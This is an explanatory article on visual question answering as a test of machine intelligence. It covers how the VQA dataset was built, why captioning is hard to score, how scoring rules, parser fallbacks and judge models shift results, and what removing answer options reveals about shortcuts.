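# Visual question answering as a measure of machine intelligence: designing benchmarks that are easy to score and hard to solve by shortcuts

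## Why answering questions about images was proposed as a test of intelligence

Visual question answering (VQA) is an artificial intelligence task in which a machine receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?", and has to reply in words. Researchers use it as a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions for comparing systems. The survey *Visual question answering* (Huynh, 2025) also mentions practical uses, such as tools that help blind people find out what is in front of them.

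Zitnick, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Machine Intelligence Through Visual Question Answering*, proposed answering questions about images as a way to measure machine intelligence. The article appeared in a special issue of *AI Magazine* on successors to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if it can convince people in conversation that it is human. The issue's editorial, *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016), called the old test "highly gameable". Its example was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot with the persona of a thirteen-year-old foreigner, which dodged questions and relied on canned one-liners. Malinowski and Fritz (2015), in *Hard to Cheat*, had already argued that images help with this problem. In open conversation the human judge can read a meaning into a vague reply, while a question about a picture requires a specific answer. The range of sensible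 answers is also narrow, which makes them easier to score.

### The trouble with captions

The obvious alternative was image captioning, where a machine writes a sentence describing a picture. Zitnick and colleagues argue in the first part of their article that captioning makes a poor test, although it is easy to explain and was popular with the public.

Image captions are hard to mark. In one example, several people wrote captions for a photograph of a man with a beer bottle. One mentioned his white T-shirt, another his black curly hair, and another the label on the bottle. All of these captions are accurate, but people write similar captions only when they keep them short and dull, such as "a man holding a beer bottle". Scoring captions by their similarity to human ones therefore rewards bland captions, while a marker who wants to reward detail has no agreed list of details to check. To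 judge a caption properly, someone has to look at the picture, decide what matters in it and compare that with the sentence, which is most of the work of writing a caption.

Programs can score image captions by counting shared words, but they do it badly. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the runs of one to four words that a caption shares with captions written by people. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) lists BLEU scores on MS COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with five human captions each. The best program scored 29.1, while captions by people scored 21.7. *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar result from a 2015 captioning contest on the same collection. Human captions ranked 13th out of 16 by BLEU, but human judges put them first by a wide margin.

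Captions are still hard to score. *ITIScore* (2026) describes even the newer measures, which use large models to grade captions, as a poor match for human preference. According to *CapProbe* (2026), some researchers have replaced direct scoring with question answering. They give the caption to a language model and check whether it can answer multiple-choice questions from the caption alone.

The other problem is that captioning may be too easy. Zitnick was also a co-author of the paper by Devlin and colleagues, who built a captioning program that never composes a sentence. It works like this:

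1. Take a new photograph and find the most similar-looking ones among 82,783 training images, typically 50 to 200 of them.
2. Pool all the human captions of those images. Ninety neighbours give 450 captions.
3. Pick the caption that most resembles the rest of the pool, and output it unchanged.

Formally, if $C$ is the pool and $Sim$ is a word-overlap score such as BLEU, the program outputs

$$c^* = \underset{c \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}} \sum_{c' \in C} Sim(c, c')$$

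A refinement adds up the similarity over only the closest cluster of captions, so that a few odd ones do not distort the choice. The selected "consensus" caption is a sentence someone wrote about a different photograph, and it tends to leave out specific details. "A red car" is a better caption than "a car" if the car is red but a much worse one if the car is blue, so the method picks the generic caption when the neighbouring images differ.

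Human judges rated 21.6% of these borrowed captions as equal to or better than a caption that a person had written for the same image. More advanced systems reached 27.3%, according to Zitnick and colleagues, and Vinyals and colleagues report the same score for their own system, a joint winner of the 2015 contest. In a separate study, Devlin and colleagues found 27.6% for borrowed captions and 34.0% for a system that writes new ones. New captions scored about six points higher in both comparisons, but programs that only copy captions, and cannot write their own, still earned roughly four fifths of the score of systems that can.

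The advanced systems also copied captions from their training data. Vinyals and colleagues found that 80% of their model's top-ranked captions appeared word for word in the training set. Changing the search procedure reduced that to 60%.

The problem may lie in the photographs rather than the task, since MS COCO contains many near-identical scenes. Zitnick and colleagues replied that people everywhere take similar pictures, so a random sample from the web has the same bias. They gave no measurements, which makes the reply somewhat weak. Devlin and colleagues found that borrowing captions works better than the caption-writing system on images with close neighbours and worse on unusual ones, which suggests that a better choice of test images would help. The VQA dataset uses the same MS COCO photographs, so any extra difficulty had to come from the questions.

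### Two requirements, and how VQA was supposed to meet them

Zitnick and colleagues drew two requirements from the captioning case. An answer must be easier to mark than to produce, and the task must not be solvable by a shortcut. A shortcut, such as borrowing a caption, is a way to reach the right answer without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

Marking relied on short answers, such as "yes", "blue" or "two", which a program can check by comparing strings. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), the long paper on the dataset, reports that 89.32% of the answers about photographs were a single word and only about 1% were longer than three words. The alternative was multiple choice, with a list of options that can be much longer for a computer than for a student.

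They relied on specific, varied questions to make the task difficult. Answering "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" requires seeing whether the person is wearing glasses and knowing what glasses are for. A stock caption written for another photograph is unlikely to contain the answer. They also had people answer without seeing the image, and took the poor results as a sign that common sense alone is not enough.

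Unlike a caption, a correct "yes" shows almost nothing of what a machine picked up from the picture, and 38% of the questions about photographs had yes-or-no answers. Agrawal and colleagues argued that the reasoning behind such an answer is often far from trivial. That is true for a person, but a marker who sees only the "yes" can't tell whether a machine reasoned or guessed, and a random guess would be right half the time.

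### The smart robot

The questions came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The researchers tried several prompts, asking workers for questions that would be hard for a "toddler", an "alien" or a "smart robot". The toddler questions were too easy. The robot questions were the most varied and interesting, so the researchers kept that prompt.

Agrawal and colleagues reproduce the instructions given to the workers who wrote the questions. The instructions describe a robot that can name every object in a scene, identify its position, colour and texture, and recognise the type of place and people's expressions. Workers had to stump the robot with a question that any human could easily answer while looking at the image. They could not ask generic questions that would fit many pictures, or questions that a person could answer without the image.

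For each image, three workers wrote one question each. The later ones saw the earlier questions, with a note that the robot could already answer them. This produced 614,163 questions on 204,721 photographs and 150,000 on 50,000 clip-art scenes, or just over 760,000 in total. The clip-art scenes were for researchers who wanted to study reasoning without having to deal with object recognition.

Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. The researchers wanted ten answers because people disagree or express the same answer in different words. For example, "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be right. Three more workers answered each question without seeing the image, which brought the total to thirteen answers per question and 9.9 million overall, described in the 2016 proposal as "around 10 million".

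The robot prompt was clever, but it worked on only one question at a time. A worker could make sure that a question needed its picture, but couldn't know that "yes" was a more common answer than "no" across the whole dataset (58.83% of the yes-or-no answers for photographs were "yes"). A machine trained on the dataset easily learns this kind of pattern. The robot was also imaginary. Workers wrote questions they thought a machine would fail, and no one tested the questions on a real one.

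### One item taken apart

*VQA*, the shorter conference version of the dataset paper by Antol, Agrawal and colleagues, includes a photograph of a fire hydrant with the question "What color is the hydrant?" Three people who saw the photograph wrote "white and orange", while three who did not see it wrote "red", "red" and "yellow".

An *item*, one unit of a benchmark, consists of an image, a question and a *reference answer*, which is the answer that counts as correct (here, "white and orange"). Each original VQA item has ten reference answers, one from each of ten workers, and a reply gets full marks if at least three workers gave it. A procedure for turning a reply into a mark is called a *scoring rule*.

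The wording of a question, or general knowledge, can make one answer likely before anyone looks at the image. This is called the *language prior*, and here it suggests "red", which is wrong. If the hydrant had been red, the same blind guess would have earned full marks, and the score would not have distinguished it from an answer based on the image.

In the *open-ended format*, a model gets the image and the question and writes its own answer. In the *multiple-choice format*, it picks from a list, whose wrong options are called *distractors*. Agrawal and colleagues built each of VQA's 18-option lists from the most common human answer, three plausible answers from people who had not seen the image, and the ten most popular answers in the dataset ("yes", "no", "2", "1", "white", "3", "red", "blue", "4", "green"). They filled the remaining places with random answers to other questions.

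*Chance level* is the accuracy expected from random guessing, here 1 in 18, or 5.6%. But a guesser who reads the question can more than double that without seeing the photograph. The question asks for a colour, which rules out "yes", "no", the numbers and most of the random entries. By this recipe, the hydrant list would hold about seven colours, and a guess among those would be right about 14% of the time.

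### From classifiers to general models

The systems that take these tests have changed a great deal since 2015. Agrawal and colleagues' best model was a classifier that turned the image and the question into lists of numbers, combined them and chose among the 1,000 most frequent answers in VQA's training data. Those covered 82.67% of the answers people had given, and the model could not produce any others. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports that later models still did poorly on questions from a different source than their training data, and concludes that they had learned the benchmark rather than the skill. Today's systems are mostly general *vision-language models*, which take images (or video) and text as input and answer in text. Their answers are not limited to a fixed list, so they can be right in words that no reference answer contains. *Improving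 Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal, 2023) showed that exact matching then marks good answers wrong. The tests have also become harder. The testing company Vals AI no longer runs its *MMMU Pro* (2026), a set of academic questions with images, on new models because the leader had reached 90.64% and the test had hit *saturation*, meaning that most models get nearly everything right and scores stop separating them. On Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answer questions about scientific images with the help of code and image-inspection tools, and the best score in November 2026 was 64%.

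### What each safeguard costs

Zitnick and colleagues acknowledged that someone might find solutions that do not need "true AI", and they planned to add new questions as old ones became too easy. In AIhub's *From Visual Question Answering to multimodal learning* (2026), Agrawal recalled that early models would ignore the image and follow the language biases in the dataset.

Answer options make marking almost effortless, but they also give away information. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that models kept about half of their multiple-choice accuracy when they could not see the video. Some of that remaining accuracy comes from lucky guesses, which the benchmark still counts.

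*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) points out that taking the options away removes those clues. But then somebody has to decide whether "mostly white with an orange cap" is correct for the hydrant. Researchers now tend to use a *judge model*, a language model that grades free-form answers as right or wrong. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* reports that changing the judge moved the scores of the same answers by up to 14.7 points.

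Guarding against language priors takes labour. The balanced version of VQA, released in 2017, increased the number of questions about the same 204,721 photographs from 614,163 to 1,105,904, with ten reference answers each, according to the VQA project's website. Deleting every item that a model can answer without the image takes less work, but it shrinks the test and removes valid questions whose correct answers are easy to guess, such as the colour of a red hydrant.

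## Scoring the same answers under different rules

A benchmark score depends on both the model's answers and the rule used to score them. Researchers can isolate the effect of the rule by saving a model's answers and scoring them again under a different one. Because the answers stay the same, any change in the score comes from the rule. This directly tests the claim that short answers are easy to score.

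### Exact matching and softer rules

Under VQA's original rule, a reply that exactly matches the answers of $n$ of the ten people scores

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right)$$

Agrawal and colleagues leave out one of the ten people, use the formula to score the reply against the other nine, repeat this for each person and average the ten results. This keeps machine scores comparable with human ones, because a person's answer has only nine others to match.

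Suppose two of the ten people wrote "tan". Eight of the ten subsets contain both of them, and there "tan" scores 2/3. The other two subsets contain only one of them, and there it scores 1/3. The final mark is

$$\frac{8 \times \frac{2}{3} + 2 \times \frac{1}{3}}{10} = 0.6$$

The same calculation gives 0.3 to an answer that one person wrote and 0.9 to one that three people wrote. An answer must therefore match four people's answers to get full marks, although three would be enough under the bare formula.

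Before comparing answers, a program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. The strings must then be identical, a rule called *exact match*. A model that calls the hydrant "orange and white" gets no credit for matching people who wrote "white and orange". Agrawal and colleagues avoided softer measures of word similarity because these often group together words like "left" and "right".

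Later benchmarks loosened the rule for particular kinds of answer. *Scene Text Visual Question Answering* (2019), which introduced the ST-VQA benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, proposed average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). It counts the single-character edits needed to turn the reply into the reference answer, divides by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. A result of 0.5 or less is scored as zero, on the assumption that the model chose the wrong text rather than misread the right text.

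For charts, the usual rule accepts a number within 5% of the reference answer, which *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) describes as an allowance for rounding. Answers in words still have to match exactly.

Both rules can give credit for wrong answers. ANLS gives "2015" a score of 0.75 when the right answer is "2014", because three of the four characters are correct. The 5% rule accepts any year from 1914 to 2114 when the right answer is 2014. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) notes that ChartQAPro, a newer chart benchmark, requires an exact match for years.

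### Errors that were right answers

When exact matching misjudges an answer, it is usually too strict. Mañas and colleagues had five people judge each of about 22,100 answers by models from the early 2020s. In 16.33% of cases, at least four of the five accepted an answer that scored below 0.5 under the VQA rule. In 1.72%, people rejected an answer that scored high.

They also sorted 400 of the wrongly failed answers by cause. About a third came from questions with several good answers, such as what a skier's sticks are for ("balance", "pushing"). Another 28% were more or less detailed than the reference answers, and 21% were synonyms of them. In 18% of cases, the question was a bad one, such as "How many sheep are there?", and the model gave a broad answer like "many".

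*What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this problem on newer models. One example pairs a photograph of a jet on a runway with the question "What airline is this?" The model answered "Air France" and was marked wrong because the reference answer was "Airfrance".

Six vision-language models answered questions from six benchmarks, and a judge model then assessed the 37,033 answers that the official rules had marked wrong. The judge saw the question, the reference answers and the model's reply, but not the image. People then reviewed 570 of these answers. They agreed with 97.6% of the judge's acceptances, and the judge had accepted 95.5% of the answers that they considered acceptable.

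The results for the four open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, vary enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | Official errors that were acceptable answers | Average gain in score after re-marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-VQA | Text in photographs | 28–48% | 9.2 points |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 21–32% | 4.9 points |
| DocVQA | Documents | 19–46% | 2.4 points |
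| InfographicVQA | Infographics | 7–9% | 2.5 points |
| ChartQA-Human | Charts, human-written items | 7–14% | 2.8 points |
| ChartQA-Machine | Charts, machine-generated items | 0–4% | 0.2 points |

Even when a large share of a model's errors are acceptable answers marked wrong, re-marking them may raise its score only a little. Qwen2.5-VL, one of the four models, scored 93.8% on DocVQA before re-marking. Nearly half of its errors there were acceptable answers, but it made so few errors that re-marking added only 2.9 points.

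Better models make fewer real errors, so marking mistakes can make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong. On a sample of 200 DocVQA questions, the official rule marked nine of GPT-5.4's answers wrong, and the judge accepted seven of them. Even on ChartQA-Machine, the judge accepted two of the seven GPT-5.4 answers marked wrong and seven of Claude Sonnet 4.6's twenty-three. These samples from the two closed models are tiny, but they suggest that the 0 to 4% range is partly specific to the four open-weight models. It is worth checking the marking before using a strong model's errors to find out what it can't do.

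There are two reasons to be careful with the headline numbers. First, Ye and colleagues list ANLS as the official rule for DocVQA and InfographicVQA but not for ST-VQA, where it originated. If they scored ST-VQA by stricter matching, part of its 28 to 48% comes from that choice. Ignoring capitals, "Air France" would have earned 0.9 under ANLS, since it differs from the reference by one space in ten characters. Second, the judge re-marked only the official errors, so scores could only go up. A wrong year within the 5% tolerance would have stayed marked correct.

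### Which answers suffer, and whether rankings change

Ye and colleagues divided answers by type. The judge accepted 39.2% of the errors on questions that call for a list and 36.4% on those that ask the model to read out text. It accepted 21.1% for numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers, and 21.4% for codes such as room numbers. In one list question, the reference answer was "[Austria, Chile]" and the model wrote "Austria and Chile". In another question, the model gave a medicine's name as "SEPTRA Suspension" and the reference answer was "SEPTRA".

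This makes sense because there are more ways to report what a sign says than to write "4". But answer type explains only part of the pattern. About 86% of the ChartQA-Machine answers are numbers or similar, yet the open-weight models' false error rate there was far below the 21.1% average for that type. In the study's statistical comparison, the benchmark predicted false errors better than the answer type did, but neither predicted them well.

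The researchers also reworded the instructions in seven harmless ways, for example by asking for "a brief, exact answer" instead of "a short exact answer only". For the two models they report in detail, this changed between 1.8% and 29.4% of the marks from right to wrong or back, depending on the model and benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL was affected more, with TextVQA scores ranging from 25.8% to 89.2%, because two of the wordings led it to write long answers. Unlike the re-marking, this experiment produced new answers, so some of the changed marks may reflect real changes in what the model said. The results still show how much a string-matching score depends on getting the model to be brief.

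Longer answers also explain much of the difference between models in *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a report on small models for phones. The report replaced strict matching with a judge on five benchmarks, and all five models it compared scored higher. Two wordy models gained 6.6 and 6.7 points on average, while the other three gained about 5. Two of those three were the report team's own models, so the switch narrowed their lead over the wordy models.

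Re-marking the answers mostly preserved the rankings in Ye and colleagues' study. Among the four open-weight models, it swapped one pair of neighbours on TextVQA and one on DocVQA, and left the order unchanged on the other four benchmarks. On TextVQA, InternVL3 rose from 82.7% to 87.5% and just passed Llama-3.2, which rose from 84.0% to 87.4%. Re-marking affects a comparison only when the models gain different amounts. Gains on TextVQA ranged from 3.4 to 6.1 points, so a lead smaller than that 2.7-point difference could come from the marking alone.

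Four models is a small sample, and rankings can change far more than they did there. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a text-only study of questions about Indian financial regulation, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from tenth place to first when a judge replaced strict scoring. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from first to ninth, although its score stayed at 89.7%, because other models' scores rose above it.

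A script can quickly correct some of these scoring errors. Ye and colleagues wrote one that tidies the replies and accepts more forms of each reference answer. It processed 166,731 answers in about 45 seconds, raised the average score by 1.34 points and turned only four correct marks into wrong ones. Most of the gain came from accepting more forms of the reference answers. But the script corrected just 17% of the false errors that the judge had found. Most of the rest required a method that can recognize paraphrases.

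### When the scorer can't find an option

Multiple choice is supposed to avoid these problems because the model only has to name a letter, but models do not always name one. A multiple-choice scorer therefore has a *parser*, which looks for an option in the response, and a *fallback* for when the parser finds nothing. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, read the scoring code of eight published benchmarks and found that the fallbacks differ widely.

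Their opening example is a question about whether an industrial part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". The model replied "The object is a nail." It had not answered the question, but the official scorer of MMAD, a benchmark on industrial inspection, marked the reply correct. The correct option was "Yes", and the scorer had picked "Yes" because its letters overlapped more with the reply. The other fallbacks would treat the same reply differently:

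| Fallback | Mark for "The object is a nail." | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest option by spelling, however distant | Correct | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA |
| Random choice | Correct half the time | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| Default answer, "yes" | Correct | POPE |
| Abstention, with no marks for an unreadable answer | Wrong | MathVision |

The eighth benchmark, MathVista, also picks the nearest option, but first has a language model try to extract the answer.

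Hasan and Lwowski then ran five open models, saved their responses and changed only the fallback. On MMAD's 1,670 questions, Pixtral-12B scored 65.6% with the nearest-option rule and 44.4% with abstention. Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% and 52.2%, a difference of 22 points. For the three other models the difference was zero, because they always gave a clean letter and the scorer never used its fallback. The problem presumably went unnoticed for so long because it doesn't appear when a benchmark is tested only on models that answer this way.

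The size of the shift depends on how often the fallback runs and how often its guess is correct. Pixtral gave no readable letter on 29% of the MMAD questions, even though the prompt asked for one. With two options and a fallback rule that favours "Yes", the scorer marked many of those responses as correct. Random choice among four options would mark only about a quarter as correct, and on MMMU, a test of academic knowledge with images, the shift was at most 9 points. MathVision had the most unreadable responses, between 54% and 69%, but its shift was zero by definition, because the researchers measured the shift against abstention and MathVision already abstains. Its scorer therefore gives no credit for random guesses, but it may still miss correct answers.

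When a response has no readable letter, both the nearest-option rule and abstention can score it wrongly. The researchers had people read 130 MMAD responses, without seeing the correct answer or any scorer's mark, and write down which option the model had chosen, if any. In the 110 responses without a readable letter, the model had committed to an option only 23% of the time, yet the nearest-option rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. Abstention gave no credit to the 17% that stated the right answer in words, such as "No."

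Another method ignores the generated text and takes the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, Llama chose "A" on 459 of 600 questions from OmniMedVQA, a medical benchmark, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time. It scored 40.3%, compared with 56.5% under the nearest-option rule.

None of the standard rules recovers what the model said. They work with spellings and probabilities rather than the meaning of the response, and often the response contains no answer. The error can raise or lower a score. On PMC-VQA, another medical benchmark, the official scorer lowered Llama's score by 19 points. Its nearest-option step runs on every response, and on 153 of the 600 questions it replaced a correct answer that the parser had already read.

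Parsers can also change scores. ScienceQA's scorer searches for the phrase "The answer is X." with a bare letter, but the models tended to put the letter in brackets. Accepting both forms, and giving no marks for the remaining unreadable responses, raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3%. A reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers, never triggered the MMAD fallback. But it repeated the options while thinking, so it scored 78.4% if the scorer took the last letter in the response and 68.9% if it took the first. MMAD's published code contains both versions.

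Hasan and Lwowski tested only models small enough for one consumer graphics card, so the 22 points may not apply to the largest models. They found no reliable change in rankings from the fallback alone. They recommend that benchmarks report how often the fallback runs and give scores under at least two rules, which would take almost no extra work. The nearest-option rule shifted scores by 0.9 points with MathVista's extra step and would have shifted them by 10 without it.

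### Language models as markers

That extra step is a small version of what judge models do for open-ended answers. An early proposal was LAVE (LLM-Assisted VQA Evaluation), by Mañas and colleagues. It works as follows:

1. Remove the rarer reference answers, those with less than a quarter of the votes of the most common one.
2. Give a language model the question, the remaining reference answers, the reply to be marked and eight worked examples.
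3. Ask it to explain its reasoning and then rate the reply 1, 2 or 3.
4. Convert the rating $r$ to a score of $(r-1)/2$, so that a doubtful or incomplete answer gets half marks.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with human judgments, where 1 would be perfect, compared with 0.60 for the original VQA rule. The advantage largely disappeared on answers from BLIP, an older model that was wrong more often. Exact matching is good at rejecting wrong answers, but GPT-3.5 sometimes accepted them, such as "sink" for the question "What is this kind of sink called?"

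Human judgments were not a very reliable standard in this study either. People's agreement with each other was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and many of the answers they disagreed on were ambiguous.

Current judges do much better on short answers. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two markers each call half the answers correct, they will agree half the time by chance, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of 0.9.

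*Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark on scientific diagrams, had three graduate students mark answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with the students' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.937, and the students agreed with each other at 0.915. In *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), one of the researchers marked 348 answers blind and agreed with the judge on 342. All six disagreements came from datasets where it is hard to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The judge was too strict in three of them and too lenient in the other three.

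*Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026) reports similar figures for questions about videos, with 95.8% agreement between judge and people and 93.7% between people. However, its annotators saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have biased them towards it. *Faithful GRPO* (2026) used a small judge to treat "a car" and "car" as the same answer, and validated it against GPT-5 rather than people, with a kappa of 0.997. This shows that the small judge can stand in for the large one, but both could still make the same mistakes.

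When a judge and a string-matching program disagree, the program is usually wrong. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compared the two on 128,613 answers to medical questions with a fixed answer and found that they agreed on 97.9%. One of the researchers reviewed 150 of the disagreements and sided with the judge in 91.3% of them. No clinician checked the labels, which matters less for fixed-answer questions than for free-form ones.

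Judges that agree closely on average can still give different scores. *MInfoVisQA* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of charts and tables in 24 languages, used three judges to mark the same saved answers from four models. More than half of each model's answers did not directly match the reference answer and were left to the judge. GPT-5.5 gave every model a higher score than GPT-6 Astra did, by 0.95 to 1.48 points, and Qwen3.8-27B gave lower scores, by 0.03 to 2.41 points. GPT-6 Astra was the judge used for the main results.

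The four models stayed in the same order, but the gaps between them changed. Scoring with Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed the best model's score but lowered the weakest model's by 2.41 points, widening the gap between them from 7.9 to 10.3 points. These shifts are small compared with the 14.7-point difference that *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* found between judges on video questions.

Judges differ most on answers that are partly right. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) tests whether models notice when a question refers to something that isn't in the image. When a different judge re-marked the answers, the top model stayed first and its score changed by less than a point, but Seed-2.0-Lite's score fell by 4.55 points. Seed-2.0-Lite often pointed out the false premise and then answered anyway, about another object or an imagined one. It isn't obvious what mark such a reply deserves, and the two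 judges marked these replies differently.

*VisionPsy-Nano* shows the same contrast between short and long answers. It compares its model with the closest rival under three judges, and its model wins on 16 of 17 benchmarks each time. The paper takes this as proof that the choice of judge does not matter, but which benchmark the model lost depended on the judge. The rival won on MMVet, which tests free-form answers, under two judges, and on MM-IFEval, which tests instruction following, under GPT-4o-mini. On the five benchmarks with short answers, the winner never changed.

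### A right answer without the image

Re-marking can show that an answer deserves credit, but not how the model arrived at it. Ye and colleagues write that the Air France model had read the aircraft's livery correctly, but their judge was given only text, so it could not check this. A model that guessed "Air France" from the question alone would have received the same mark. The researchers acknowledge the general point and treat the judge's verdicts as evidence about the wording of answers, not about what the model saw. A text-only judge also relies on the reference answer, so a mistake there stays in the score.

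Showing the image to the judge does not solve the problem. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that seeing the image improved judges' accuracy by less than 3% on one test set and less than 5% on another. The judges tended to prefer the more informative answer, and when the researchers made that preference misleading in half the cases, accuracy fell to about 55%, slightly better than guessing. In *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini judged whether a verb described a photograph. Both accepted too many verbs, and they differed considerably from each other.

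Even a judge who never makes mistakes can't tell from a correct answer, such as that a hydrant is red, whether the model used the image or guessed. To find that out, researchers have to change the model's input and collect new answers.

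## Asking the same questions with and without answer options

The simplest change is to remove the answer options. If a model picks "white and orange" from a list but writes "red" when there is no list, its first answer depended partly on the list. Several groups have compared the two formats on the same questions, and models usually score lower without options. The drop is harder to explain, because options allow lucky guesses but also provide legitimate help by showing what sort of answer is expected.

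### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and picks at random among $k$ options on the rest. Its expected score is

$$S = p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

A model that knows half the answers scores 75% with two options, 62.5% with four and 55% with ten. Adding options therefore brings the score closer to what the model knows. The formula also works backwards, as a correction for guessing:

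$$p = \frac{S - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

A score of 62.5% on four-option questions, for example, corresponds to knowing half the answers.

This assumes that a model either knows an answer or has no idea, and usually it has some idea. If it can rule out $e$ of the wrong options, it guesses among the remaining $k - e$:

$$S = p + \frac{1-p}{k-e}$$

Extra answer options only help if they are believable. On a ten-option test, a model that can answer half the questions and rule out seven options on each of the others scores 66.7% if it guesses among the remaining three. With four options and blind guessing on the questions it can't answer, it would score 62.5%. The standard correction for guessing, which assumes blind guessing among all ten options, would estimate that the model can answer 63% of the questions instead of 50%.

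A model can sometimes rule out answer options without looking at the picture or video. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* gives an example from EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos. The question asks for two materials that someone used to stir paint in a coconut shell, and only one of the five options names two materials.

The researchers also tried five rules that use no AI model, such as picking the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. On each of six video benchmarks, the best rule beat chance by 2.9 to 9.7 points. They chose the best rule for each benchmark after seeing the results, so a rule chosen in advance would do somewhat worse.

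### Six video benchmarks with the options removed

The same researchers compared the two formats in detail by having Gemini 3.6 Flash answer the questions of all six benchmarks once with the options and once without them, using the same video frames both times. The benchmarks have no free-form reference answers, so the researchers used the text of the correct option as the reference. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini, rated each free-form answer from 0 to 100. A rating of 80 or more, described in the judges' instructions as "mostly correct", counted as right.

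| Benchmark | With options | Free answers, Claude as judge | Free answers, GPT as judge | Free answers matched to options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 86.7% | 63.2% | 54.0% | 77.1% |
| EgoSchema | 80.6% | 22.6% | 30.2% | 73.9% |
| LVBench | 84.1% | 63.8% | 56.0% | 67.7% |
| QBench-Video | 74.7% | 64.2% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Perception Test | 82.6% | 65.6% | 64.5% | 69.8% |
| Video-MME v2 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 38.0% | 49.3% |

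Much of the very large drop on EgoSchema comes from the marking. Many EgoSchema questions ask for a summary of a whole video, and the reference answer is a full sentence that a free answer rarely covers completely. Both judges gave Gemini's answers an average rating of about 58, so many must have been partly right, but few reached 80.

The size of the gap depends heavily on that cut-off. Across all the systems in the study and both judges, multiple-choice scores were higher than free-answer scores by an average of 13 points with a cut-off of 50, 29 points with 80 and 42 points with 90. With any cut-off of 60 or more, free-answer scores were never higher. It is safe to conclude that options raise scores, but no single figure for the increase means much.

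The last column of the table is meant to remove the effect of wording. Another language model, given the question, the free answer and the options but not the video, chose the option closest in meaning to the free answer, or none. If Gemini's free answers were right but oddly worded, this matching should recover the full multiple-choice score. It nearly did on EgoSchema, but left a gap of 19 points on Video-MME v2.

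Matching can make scores too high or too low. A vague answer can be marked correct because it is closer to the right option than to the others. An answer that fits no option counts as wrong, whereas a model that sees the options can always guess, but this second effect is fairly small. On LVBench, the matcher found no suitable option for 12.6% of the answers. Random guesses on those would have added about 3 points, and the matched score would still have been 13 points below the multiple-choice score.

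When the researchers replaced the video with a black screen, Gemini's multiple-choice score fell by about half, as it had when they removed the video. When they hid the question and the options, leaving only the video and an instruction to name a letter, scores fell to roughly chance level, so Gemini was not exploiting a tendency for correct answers to fall on a particular letter.

### Showing the options late

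Three of the systems in the study were *agents*, programs in which a model searches a video over many steps, calling tools to find clips or inspect frames. Options could help an agent during the search, by suggesting what to look for, or at the end, when it chooses an answer. The researchers separated the two with a method they call Option-Delayed Replay:

1. The agent works on the question without any options, and a program saves every step.
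2. The program restores a saved step, including everything the agent had found by then.
3. It adds the options to the question and lets the agent continue. If it restores the last step, the agent can no longer search and has to choose.

On EgoSchema, a proprietary agent called Gaia scored 81.0% when given the answer options from the start and 80.8% when given them only at the last step. Without the options, its answers scored 18.2% or 24.2%, depending on the judge, and 72.8% after they were matched to the options.

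This pattern held for all three agents on all six benchmarks. Last-step scores were never more than 3.4 points below the ordinary multiple-choice scores, and they were higher than the matched scores in 17 of the 18 cases. Resuming a saved run without showing the options made no systematic difference, so the gain came from the options, not from the replay.

Agents that saw the options halfway through searched for clips slightly more often and inspected individual frames slightly less, but they did not stop earlier or move to different parts of the video. One agent, Deep Video Discovery, scored 1.5 points higher on NExT-QA and 2.5 points higher on Video-MME v2 when it saw the options halfway through than when it had them from the start.

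So options help mainly when the agent chooses its answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* fairly describes the option-free search as "faithful", since the options could not influence it. But when the agent makes its final choice, it sees the same list as in any multiple-choice test, with the same clues. Gaia scored 44.4% on EgoSchema from the questions and options alone, with no video, so an agent whose search found nothing useful could still get more than half of its usual score from the final choice.

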